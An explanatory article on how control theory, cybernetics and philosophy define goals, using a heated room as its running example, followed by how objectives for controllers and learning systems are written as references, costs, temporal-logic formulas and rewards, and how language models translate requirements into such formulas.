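# Control-theoretic goals for AI systems and the counterexamples to them

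## What is a goal in control theory and cybernetics?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a physical system behave in a required way by measuring it and acting on it. Cybernetics, which took shape in the 1940s, extends this study to animals and people. Both fields define a goal without mentioning thoughts or wishes, as either a target state or whatever state a system moves toward by reducing error. Thermostats, autopilots and guided missiles all have goals in this sense. Engineers use the same idea when they write objectives for AI systems and try to prove that the systems meet them. Philosophers have long objected that these definitions apply to things that have no goals, and that they miss or misdescribe the goals of animals.

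The definition sounds like a single one. It is really several, and a heated room is enough to pull them apart.

### A heated room

Suppose a room has a heater, a thermometer and a dial. Engineers call the room the plant, meaning the part of the world that a controller acts on. The controller determines actions from measurements. Here it is a circuit that reads the thermometer and sets the heater's power. The dial holds the reference, or set-point, which is the value that the controller compares with its measurement. The error is the reference minus the measured temperature. Cold weather and open windows are disturbances, which are influences on the room that the controller does not determine. This is negative feedback because the heater's power depends on the error and tends to reduce it. The controller and room form a closed loop because the heater changes the temperature, which in turn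 changes the heater's power.

*A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) divides the loop into four functions. An input device turns the state of the environment, v, into a feedback signal, f = F(v). A comparator subtracts that signal from the reference to give the error, e = r − f. An output device turns the error into an action, o = O(e), and the environment turns the action into a new state, v = E(o). In the room, the thermometer is the input device, the circuit is the comparator, the heater is the output device, and the air and walls are the environment.

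Most household thermostats simply switch the heating on and off. A heater whose power varies in proportion to the error is easier to calculate with. Let T be the room's temperature and T_out the temperature outdoors. The heater supplies K(r − T) units of heat, where K, the gain, is the number of units supplied for each degree of error. The walls lose h(T − T_out) units, where h measures how badly they leak. The temperature stops changing when the two amounts are equal:

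K(r − T) = h(T − T_out), and therefore T = (K·r + h·T_out) / (K + h).

With the dial at r = 20, T_out = 0, h = 1 and K = 4, the room settles at 80/5 = 16 °C. The error is then 4 degrees, so the heater supplies 16 units of heat, which matches the 16 lost through the walls. The room never reaches 20, because there the error would be zero and the heater would be off while the walls still lost 20 units. With this heater, the room would reach 20 only if it lost no heat. Powers and colleagues describe the general case, in which the environment resists and a loop settles with just enough error to maintain its output.

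A higher gain shrinks the gap. With K = 9, the room settles at 180/10 = 18 °C. The gap is h(r − T_out)/(K + h), so no finite gain eliminates it. For h = 1, it is 1/(K + 1) of the 20-degree difference between the outside temperature and the thermostat setting. *First-order system with proportional control*, from Dynamics and Control's course notes, derives the same fraction and adds that it does not depend on how quickly the system responds. A high gain also causes problems in real equipment. Zywno's *Introduction to Control Systems* lists oscillation, wear, and demands that exceed what the controller can deliver.

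Feedback still reduces the effect of the weather. If the outside temperature drops to −10 °C, the room with K = 4 falls from 16 °C to 14 °C. With a heater fixed at 16 units, it would fall to 6 °C.

Engineers remove the gap with integral action. They add a second term to the heater's power, proportional to the sum of all past error. While the room is below 20 °C, the sum keeps growing, and so does the heat it adds. The sum stays constant only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at a steady temperature, that temperature must be 20 °C. At that point the proportional term contributes nothing and the integral term supplies all 20 units. Stanford University's slide deck *Integral action* calls this zero steady-state tracking error. An integrator on its own responds slowly and tends to oscillate, as the lecture notes *PI control* show for a simple system, so designers usually keep the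 proportional term. This all assumes the heater can supply 20 units.

### Three candidates for the goal

One definition says that a system's goal is its reference, a value inside the mechanism that one can read off the dial. By this definition, the goal of the room with K = 4 is 20 °C.

Another answer is 16 °C. Here the goal is the state in which the closed loop settles, and one finds it by waiting.

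The remaining definition identifies a goal by how the system reaches an outcome. A system has plasticity with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different paths. It has persistence if it makes compensating changes when disturbances within some range threaten the outcome. The room reaches 16 °C whether it starts at 5 or 25, and if a visitor props the door open for a minute, the heater works harder and the room returns to 16. But a lasting change in the weather changes the temperature at which the room settles, to 14 when it is −10 °C outdoors and to 18 when it is +10. Across that range of weather, the outcome the room maintains is the band between 14 and 18. The goal under this definition therefore depends on which disturbances one counts and how long one lets them last.

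This table gives the three values for several versions of the room, with the weather at 0 °C for the settled state and between −10 and +10 °C for the persistent outcome.

| Controller | Reference | Settled state | Persistent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, K = 4 | 20 | 16 | 14 to 18 |
| Proportional, K = 9 | 20 | 18 | 17 to 19 |
| With integral action | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| With integral action, thermometer reading 2 degrees low | 20 | 22 | 22 |

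With integral action and an accurate thermometer, all three definitions agree, which is probably why people treat them as the same. With a faulty thermometer they differ again, however good the controller is. If the setpoint is 20 and the thermometer reads two degrees low, the error reaches zero when the room is at 22, and nothing inside the loop detects the mistake. Powers and colleagues thought it extremely important that a control system reacts only to the signals from its own input device, not to the environment itself.

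### Goals as error correction

Steam-engine governors used negative feedback in the nineteenth century, long before cybernetics began. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that used tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended one. He and Bigelow then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to apply the idea to both machines and animals.

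*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a "final condition", in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. A clock is not purposeful, because its movement is orderly but not directed to a final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, since a person can aim it at a target or fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because the purpose is intrinsic to the machine.

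"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague. It therefore reserves the word "teleological" for a narrower class of behaviour, in which "signals from the goal" correct the action while it is under way. Teleological behaviour in this sense is controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as the purpose. As evidence that this fits living things, the paper describes patients with damage to the cerebellum. When asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient moves the hand in wider and wider swings until the water spills, much as a badly damped machine overshoots its target by more at each correction.

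The paper is not quite consistent about whether purpose needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but then describes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any nerve signal to correct. The snake presumably must at least see the frog beforehand, and the paper requires signals from the goal only "at some time". The phrase "signals from the goal" fits some cases better than others. A torpedo can follow something that its target gives off, but a temperature of 20 °C gives off no signal. The thermometer registers the present temperature, and the target value comes from the dial. For the heated room, the definition therefore allows the goal to be either the value on the dial or the final state that an observer sees, and with K = 4 these are four degrees apart.

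Powers and colleagues model human behaviour with control loops, and they treat the goal of each loop as its reference signal, which lies inside the organism. Another loop sets this signal. First-order systems, which correspond largely to the spinal reflexes, adjust the muscles until the sensed position matches a reference. Second-order systems act on the muscles only indirectly, by setting the references for the first-order systems, and further orders stack on top of these. A householder who feels chilly and turns the dial from 20 to 22 plays the second-order part in the heated room, controlling a sensation of warmth by setting a new value of r.

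On this account, the same dial reading is a goal for one loop and a means for the loop above it. An observer also cannot see the goal directly. Powers later tried to address this difficulty with a test in which the observer disturbs a variable and checks whether the system resists.

### Goals as sets of acceptable outcomes

A different tradition defines goal-directedness by results and leaves the mechanism open. Gerd Sommerhoff proposed in 1950 that the mark of goal-directed activity is what he called directive correlation. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby seems to have spent some time putting the idea into set theory, judging by the 1958 and 1959 entries under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* in the index to his journals. Readers today usually encounter the version in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

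Their example is a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The bird comes at one angle or another, the wind varies, the hunter happens to be standing awkwardly. Call the set of such disturbances D. Each disturbance d in D has an effect φ(d) on the bird and the gun, and it also evokes a response ρ(d) in the hunter's brain. The two together produce an outcome ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)), and some outcomes, the ones in which the shot hits the bird, form the good set G. The hunter is a good regulator for the goal G if

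ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) belongs to G for every d in D.

The correlation is the match between aim and flight, which both vary with the same disturbance. The formula contains no reference and no error signal, and its goal is the set G.

The choice of definition affects which systems count as goal-directed. If the room's thermometer is replaced with one outside the window, and the heater supplies 20 units of heat when it is 0 °C outdoors and 30 units when it is −10 °C, the room stays at 20 °C in both kinds of weather, although no instrument measures its temperature. Conant and Ashby call this cause-controlled regulation and rank it above error-controlled regulation, which cannot act until an error has occurred. A cow's blood must cool a little before the temperature centre in its brain can respond, but nerves in its skin detect cold air at once, so the animal starts to generate heat before its blood cools.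 Adding integral action to an error-controlled heater removes the error that would otherwise remain once the room settles, but the room must still cool before the controller responds. The heater with the outdoor thermometer is not teleological by the strict definition of 1943, because no error controls it, but it regulates perfectly by Sommerhoff's.

It does so only for the disturbances in D. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and someone opens a window, doubling h. The outdoor thermometer's reading does not change, so the heater still supplies 20 units and the room cools to 10 °C. The room with feedback control and K = 9 would have cooled only to about 16 °C. A claim that a system has the goal G is therefore incomplete without a specified D.

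Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes regulation as a game between a disturber D and a regulator R. D picks a row of the table below, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the target is a, R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. But R could force b or c every time just as easily. The table determines which outcomes R can force, but the target has to come from outside the table.

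Ashby then considers larger tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Suppose D has nine moves and R has three. R must use some column for at least three of the nine rows, and the outcomes in that column are all different, so at least three different outcomes will occur whatever R's strategy. In general, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below D's number of moves divided by R's, which is the law of requisite variety. For example, a heater with three power settings cannot hold a room to a single temperature in nine kinds of weather if each kind gives a different temperature at any one setting, though it may well hold the room within a band.

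Many goals of living things are ranges of acceptable values. *Goal-directedness*, a Principia Cybernetica Web entry by F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn, says that a goal may be a subset of acceptable states. It uses the term "essential variables" for quantities that must stay within limits for the system to survive, such as human body temperature, which must stay between roughly 35 and 40 °C. Ashby's homeostat, his machine model of adaptation, also had a small number of essential variables, according to the introduction to a 2022 posting of his *Principles of the self-organizing system*.

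Heylighen and Joslyn also point out that goal-directedness is close to ordinary stability. A stable system returns to its equilibrium unaided, they hold, whereas a goal-directed system must work to maintain a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium. The heated room counts as goal-directed by this criterion, because without the heater it would settle at the outdoor temperature.

One variant leaves out the target. For the theorem that gives their paper its title, Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their scatter, is as low as possible. The theorem states that the simplest such regulator acts as a function of the events in the system it regulates. A heater that held the room at exactly 5 °C all winter would score perfectly, because low entropy requires only that the outcome be constant. Someone still has to decide whether that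 outcome is the goal.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers who took up the subject wanted one definition that would cover a falcon, a kidney and a missile. They could start from the work of the marine biologist E. S. Russell, who described the characteristics of directed activity in a 1945 chapter, since abridged as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. His summary includes persistence toward a goal, alternative means to the same end, and results achieved despite difficulties. As a definition, this would be circular because it uses the words "goal" and "end".

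R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 tried to describe goal-directedness in purely causal language, using the terms plasticity and persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates them with a falcon, which can start anywhere in a field and make its way to nearby prey (plasticity), and which changes course if the prey runs or an obstacle intervenes (persistence). Nagel's favourite example was how the human body keeps the water content of blood at about 90 per cent. He added a condition on the independence of a system's parts, meant to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

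Under this definition, whether a system has a goal depends on its present organisation, not on its history or its maker's wishes. A machine that came together by accident could have a goal if it had the right organisation, and a designed machine could have a goal that nobody intended. Tugby cites a later remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon might turn out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. These philosophers left the designer's intentions out because they hoped to explain purpose in terms that were not themselves purposive.

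### Purpose without future causes

Everyone discussed here hoped to gain a respectable way to talk about purpose. Teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, had a bad reputation, which Rosenblueth and colleagues attributed chiefly to the assumption that it requires a cause later than its effect. Feedback requires no such cause. The heater's power at noon depends on the dial setting and the thermometer reading at noon. It does not depend on a future temperature of 20 °C, which the room with K = 4 never reaches.

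They also hoped to do without hidden minds. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) describes Nagel's arguments against two rival views. The first ties goals to intentions. It avoids backward causation, because the intention precedes the act, but Nagel thought it could not account for goals in kidneys, tadpoles or machines. The second, held by the biologist Ernst Mayr, ties goals to a program, chiefly a genetic one, that exists before the process it guides. Nagel's main objection was that people judge that a process has a goal without observing the program, so the judgement must rest on behaviour. Okasha finds this objection weak, and he seems right, because how people know that a thing has a goal is a separate question from what its having a goal consists in. The same reply defends the reference definition, since a thermostat's goal could consist in its dial setting even if the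 dial were locked in a box and only the temperature could be observed.

### Two senses of "counterexample"

An engineer who wants a room to be comfortable might require that, from any starting temperature between 5 and 25 °C and with the weather at 0 °C, the room must settle within one degree of 20 °C. Such a formal statement of acceptable behaviour is called a specification. The room with K = 4 violates this specification on every run, and each of those runs is a counterexample. A counterexample shows that the system is at fault, or perhaps that the requirement was too strict. Here, adding integral action to the controller makes the room meet the specification.

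When it is 0 °C outdoors, a room with no heater settles at 0 °C, whatever temperature it starts from. If a goal is just the state in which a system settles, the room has the goal of matching the outdoor temperature. That is absurd, so the room is a counterexample to the definition, meaning a system that the definition classifies wrongly. A defender of the definition has to change it or accept the absurd result. Nagel argued against Mayr in the same way, observing that the knee reflex follows a program but does not seem to be goal-directed.

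These counterexamples depend on a prior judgement about which things have goals. Okasha notes that Mayr and Nagel both treated such judgements as data for testing a theory, assuming that goal-directedness is an objective property, and he doubts that they were justified in assuming this. An engineer with a written specification does not have this problem, because the specification determines what counts as a violation.

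A person may be in either position with an AI system. Whoever writes the objective knows what it was meant to be and can search for runs that violate it. But someone trying to find out what objective a trained system has may have no labelled dial to read, only a record of behaviour and a definition of a goal with which to interpret it. If the definition is wrong, the observer will misread the behaviour. Suppose an observer watches the room with K = 4, sees it return to 16 °C each time a door is opened, and records 16 °C as its goal. If somebody then raises the gain to 9, the observer will expect the more powerful controller to hold the room more tightly to 16 °C, but the temperature will rise to 18 °C.

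## How is an objective written so that a controller or learning system can pursue it?

A designer usually begins with a goal stated in words, such as "keep the room between 19 and 21 °C, and if someone opens a window, get back into that range within ten minutes". Neither a heating circuit nor a learning algorithm can act on that sentence directly, so the designer has to rewrite it as a number, a formula or a function. There are five main ways to do this, and each tends to lose part of the sentence's meaning.

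### References, costs and sets

The simplest form of objective is a reference. The designer sets r = 20, the middle of the range, and a controller with integral action brings the error to zero. This objective omits the range. The householder does not mind whether the room is at 19.5 or 20 °C, but the controller treats 19.5 °C as half a degree of error and uses heat to remove it. The objective also omits the ten-minute deadline, although the designer can tune the gains until the room recovers in time.

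A quadratic cost adds a price for effort. If u is the heat supplied in a given minute, the controller has to minimise the sum over all minutes of

(T − 20)² + ρu²,

where ρ sets the price of heat. Control engineers like this form because, when the plant is linear, the best controller works out as a fixed set of gains. It also makes the compromise between comfort and effort explicit. With 0 °C outdoors and h = 1, a settled room loses T units of heat, so u = T and the cost per minute is lowest at T = 20/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 1/4 that is 16 °C, which is where the proportional heater with K = 4 settled. To keep the room at 19 °C or above, ρ must be no more than 1/19. Even then the cost contains no range. Leaving heat aside, one minute at 16 °C costs as much as sixteen minutes at 19 °C, although only the minute at 16 °C breaks the rule.

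*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes writing objectives for language models in control-theoretic terms. In its toy example, the plant is the training process, the state is the vector of the model's weights, and the controller minimises a quadratic cost on the state's distance from a target vector. The aim is to hold some score of the model's output near a target value, and the paper's illustration is keeping a toxicity score at or below a threshold. But this threshold is an upper limit rather than a target, so a quadratic cost centred on it would penalise a model for being less toxic than required.

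A reach-avoid specification uses sets instead of a target value. The designer might require the room to enter the range from 19 to 21 °C within ten minutes of the window's opening, without first falling below 12 °C. The 12 °C limit is new, because the original sentence named nothing to avoid. This form includes the deadline, and all temperatures inside the range are equally acceptable. But it covers only one recovery and stops applying once the room enters the range. A heater could run at full power, bring the room to 19 °C in the sixth minute, continue to 26 °C, and still meet the specification.

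To require a system to stay within certain states, engineers define a safe set using a function φ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For example, φ(T) = 1 − |T − 20| defines the set of values of T from 19 to 21. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) combine such a set with a risk threshold ε. Their controller minimises a separate cost, but it must keep the expected probability of staying in the set over a fixed number of future steps at 1 − ε or more.

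### Temporal logic and robustness scores

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the order of events as well as sets of states. Each formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states. The formula X a means that a holds at the next step, G a that it holds at every step, F a that it holds at some step, and a U b that b eventually holds and a holds at every step until then. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives three standard control problems as examples. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is written G *up*, getting a car to the top of a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G *up*.

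For the room, let *comfort* be true when the temperature is between 19 and 21 °C, and let *opened* be true in the minute when someone opens a window. The obvious translation of the second half of the sentence is

G(*opened* → F[0,10] *comfort*),

where F[0,10] means "at some point in the next ten minutes, counting from now". In plain LTL with one reading a minute, the designer would have to spell this out as *comfort* or X *comfort* or XX *comfort*, and so on up to ten Xs. Unfortunately the formula is wrong. When the window opens the room is still at 20 °C, so *comfort* is true at that very moment, the requirement is met, and the room may then freeze.

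A better attempt is G(*recent* ∨ *comfort*), where *recent* is true for ten minutes after each opening. This covers both halves of the sentence, because the room must be in range whenever no window has opened in the past ten minutes. But if visitors open a window every nine minutes, *recent* stays true and the room may stay cold all day. The English sentence does not specify whether that is acceptable.

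Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version for real-valued measurements. Its basic statements are inequalities such as T ≥ 19, and its operators carry time intervals, like the [0,10] above. It also allows a score for how well a run satisfies a formula, which engineers call its robustness. For *comfort*, the margin of a reading is its distance from the nearer limit, with a minus sign if the reading is out of range:

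margin(T) = min(T − 19, 21 − T).

The score of G *comfort* is the smallest margin in the run, because G requires comfort at every moment. The score of F *comfort* is the largest margin, because F requires comfort at only one moment. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

Readings of 20.0, 20.6 and 19.2 have margins of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the run scores 0.2 on G *comfort*. A fourth reading of 18.7 would have a margin of −0.3 and lower the run's score to −0.3. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. With a score of 0.2, every reading could be off by up to 0.2 degrees and the true temperatures would still be in range, but a thermometer that reads two degrees low is far outside that allowance.

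In the longer formula, *recent* is either true or false, so by convention it scores plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. Readings from the ten minutes after an opening then do not affect the minimum, as intended.

The table compares three ways of scoring a run. Each run lasts an hour, with a reading every minute and no open windows. The squared error leaves out the price of heat.

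| Run | Total squared error | Readings in range | Robustness of G *comfort* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.1 °C throughout | 48.6 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 20 °C, with one reading of 18.7 | 1.69 | 59 | −0.3 |
| 20 °C, with five readings of 18 | 20 | 55 | −1 |
| 18.8 °C throughout | 86.4 | 0 | −0.2 |

Only the room at 19.1 °C meets the requirement, and two of the rooms that fail have a lower squared error. The room at 19.1 °C has the highest robustness, but a room that was too cold for the entire hour scores higher than one with a single lapse, because the minimum doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts. Maximising robustness also favours holding the room at exactly 20 °C, the only steady temperature with the top score of 1.0, so the range in effect becomes a reference again.

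### What a reward can express

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so it corresponds to the controller. Later rewards typically count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest state and action.

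A natural reward for the room is one point for every minute in range. Suppose someone opens a window twice in a day. A controller that recovers in ten minutes each time loses 20 points. One that recovers in two minutes the first time and sixteen the second loses 18, so it earns more even though it breaks the rule.

The temperature alone does not show how long ago the window opened. If the designer adds a timer to the state, the reward can subtract a point only when the timer has passed ten minutes and the room is still out of range. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) discusses reward machines, a more general device in which the reward function has internal states that change as events occur. Either device can express the deadline, but the total reward still adds up violations, even though the original sentence forbids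 them.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward on their given states. In the paper's setup, Alice has a task in mind and Bob maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice can define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of some fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal and every other policy earns strictly less. For each of the three types of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

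The proof assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and rewards, and a discount factor that Alice takes as given. Abel and colleagues measure a policy by its value from the starting state and ignore whether a reward might help learning.

A building with two heaters, A and B, provides a small example. One heater runs by day and one by night, and the owner wants each to take one of the shifts so that they wear evenly. The owner does not care which takes which. Write AB for the policy that uses A by day and B by night. A Markov reward gives one number for each heater by day and one for each heater by night, and the value of a policy is the sum of a day part and a night part. Therefore

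V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

The owner wants each policy on the left to beat both policies on the right, which is impossible when the two sums are equal. Abel and colleagues use the same exclusive-or pattern. They also describe a grid world where the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward captures the task.

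Another example is less troubling, because most people would probably say that the two policies in it don't really differ. Alice accepts one and rejects the other, but they differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can give them different values from the starting state.

These cases are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The proportion that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time by computing how often each policy would visit each state and solving a set of linear inequalities. However, Alice needs to know the environment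 to use it, and a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may not have one that works in both.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for a reward to capture it. They define a goal as preferences over histories, which are finite records of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward reproduces these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The discount in their theorem may vary from one step to another.

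Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: the preferences compare every pair of options.
- Transitivity: they do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option lies between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

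The fifth is new. If the same step t comes before two histories, it multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Utility then has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

A step can therefore weaken or erase a preference, but never reverse it. The owner of the two heaters has a preference that does reverse, because the better heater at night is the one that did not run by day. The remedy, similar to the timer, is to include in the state which heater ran by day, so that a reward can depend on it. Bowling and colleagues exclude the example with the unreachable state by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories that the policies produce.

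Independence is harder to accept as a condition on every goal. Suppose the owner wants as much comfort as possible while expected heat use stays at or below 10 units. Plan P gives 5 points of comfort and uses 10 units, plan Q gives 8 and uses 14, and plan R gives none and uses 4. The owner prefers P to Q because Q exceeds the budget. Now suppose a fair coin decides between P and R, or between Q and R. On average, the toss with P gives 2.5 points for 7 units, and the toss with Q gives 4 points for 9 units. Both are within budget, so the owner now prefers the toss with Q, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. An engineer whose contract includes an energy budget might reply that the notion is too narrow. The objective of Wang and colleagues, a cost subject to a limit on risk,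 is also constrained.

An objective that penalises variability can conflict with the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to add 0 or 1, and its objective is the mean total minus λ times the variance. Always adding 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. Adding 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The second policy is better when λ is above 2, but the agent has to remember the first number to follow it. Again, including that number in the state solves the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers risk-sensitive, multi-objective and modal tasks. For three ways of ranking policies, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to exist, where Abel and colleagues had given only counterexamples.

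### Learning to satisfy a formula

A designer could keep the temporal-logic formula and have a system learn by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of the room, to maximize the probability that the formula holds. The usual standard for such learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials it needs may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same bound must hold in every environment of that size.

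Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of opening steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. In their example, an agent in state g has the objective F h and can take two actions. One leads to h with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g. The other leads, with the same probability p, to a trap the agent cannot leave. The agent does not know which action is which.

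The right action succeeds with probability 1 however small p is, because F sets no deadline and the agent can keep trying. But the agent can only guess which action is right until it has seen one of them take effect. The chance that it has seen this in N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. After 1,000 tries, that is 63 per cent if p is one in a thousand and 0.1 per cent if p is one in a million. To be right with probability 0.9, the agent needs at least about 1,600 tries in the first case and 1.6 million in the second, and no fixed number of tries is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this example with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

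Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues show that translating the formula into a discounted reward fails even when the objective is only to reach a state eventually. Their proof uses a choice between a quick, risky action and a slow, certain one.

Suppose the quick action reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good, while the slow action succeeds with probability 0.01 at each step and so, if repeated, is certain to succeed eventually. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the quick action has a value of 0.89 and the slow one about 0.50, so the agent chooses the quick action even though it may fail. Raising γ to 0.999 fixes this by changing the values to 0.90 and 0.91. But if the slow action's chance per step is 0.001, its value falls to 0.50 again. The theorem rules out any discounted reward fixed in advance,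 even one that depends on the whole history. For each known environment, a large enough discount factor works if states are added to track progress through the formula, but how large it must be depends on the probabilities that the agent has yet to learn.

Safety objectives, which require something to remain true for ever, are fragile in a related way. A room that stays in range with probability 1 at each step is perfectly safe. If the probability is 0.999, the room has a 99 per cent chance of staying in range for ten steps, a 37 per cent chance for a thousand, and no chance of doing so for ever. Alur and colleagues build an example in which an arbitrarily small change of this kind makes the best policy worthless and the worst policy the best. They use this sensitivity to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications in general. A concurrent theorem by Yang and colleagues covers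 more formulas.

For the room, the practical solution is to replace "always" with a fixed period. G(*recent* ∨ *comfort*) has no horizon, but the same requirement for one day, with 1,440 readings, is finitary. It would be extremely long if written out in LTL, and Yang and colleagues see the ability to express such requirements briefly as an advantage of some newer specification languages. A designer who knows the smallest transition probability in the environment can have a guarantee without a fixed horizon. Some algorithms instead report whatever ε they have reached, but an ε of 1, which is possible, guarantees nothing.

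Later work has looked for weaker conditions. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that computable continuity is sufficient. Roughly, an objective is continuous if a long enough part of a run determines the value of the whole to any desired accuracy. This is true of a discounted sum but not of F h. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm for LTL itself. By the 2021 theorem, the number of samples any such algorithm uses must depend on some property of the environment besides its size.

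These are all worst-case results. In an ordinary room, a decisive event probably does not depend on a one-in-a-million transition, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that many of the methods without guarantees work well in experiments. But for a requirement with no end date, the designer cannot choose a number of trials before anyone has measured the room and be sure that the controller will be nearly optimal after them.

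### From sentences to formulas

Writing temporal logic takes training, and the mistake with F[0,10] suggests how easy it is to write the wrong formula. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to translate sentences into formulas, but the error rates depend heavily on the kind of sentence.

On the academic benchmarks Circuit, Navigation and Office Email, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that its system, Req2LTL, produced exactly the reference formula in 95.3, 94.5 and 96.7 per cent of cases. Rival tools scored between about 90 and 96.5 per cent. The formulas in these tests are short and regular, with placeholders for the actual events. The underlying model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

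Accuracy was much lower for NL2CTL, which translates requirements into computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that describes branching futures. Its fairly small model, T5-Large, was trained on synthetic examples and reached 46.4 per cent accuracy, while a language model prompted with a few examples reached 2 per cent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) cites these figures and then tests newer models on messier text.

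The researchers asked six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents into a formula five times. They rated 8 of the requirements hard or very hard. They judged all 450 formulas by hand, because a loosely worded requirement often has several correct formalisations. They conclude that general-purpose models can now be useful in practice without special training, as assistants in a process that people still supervise. With 15 requirements, each one shifts a model's average by up to nearly 7 percentage points, so small differences between models would mean little.

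Newcomb and Ochoa's main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k translations is correct. If one of five translations is right, pass@1 is 20 per cent, pass@3 is 60 and pass@5 is 100. A high pass@5 therefore helps only users who can recognise the right formula, and the people who most need the tool cannot. Newcomb and Ochoa also measure how often a model repeats the same formula, but a model could produce G(*opened* → F[0,10] *comfort*) all five times even if it is the wrong translation. To help readers who do not know the logic, they have each model explain which words of the requirement correspond to which part of the formula. An earlier tool, NL2Spec, lets the user correct these partial translations one at a time.

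Wang and colleagues use the language model only to turn a driver's instructions into a safe set and other settings, such as initial estimates of road conditions. A separate mathematical condition on each control action keeps the car within the set with the required probability. They argue that this is more reliable than having the model write the barrier function that some other safety methods need, because different functions for the same safe set can lead to very different driving. After a run, a second model revises the settings using the driver's latest instruction and a record of what happened. The guarantee applies to the safe set the model wrote, even if the driver meant a different one.

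## How is a controller proved to meet its objective?

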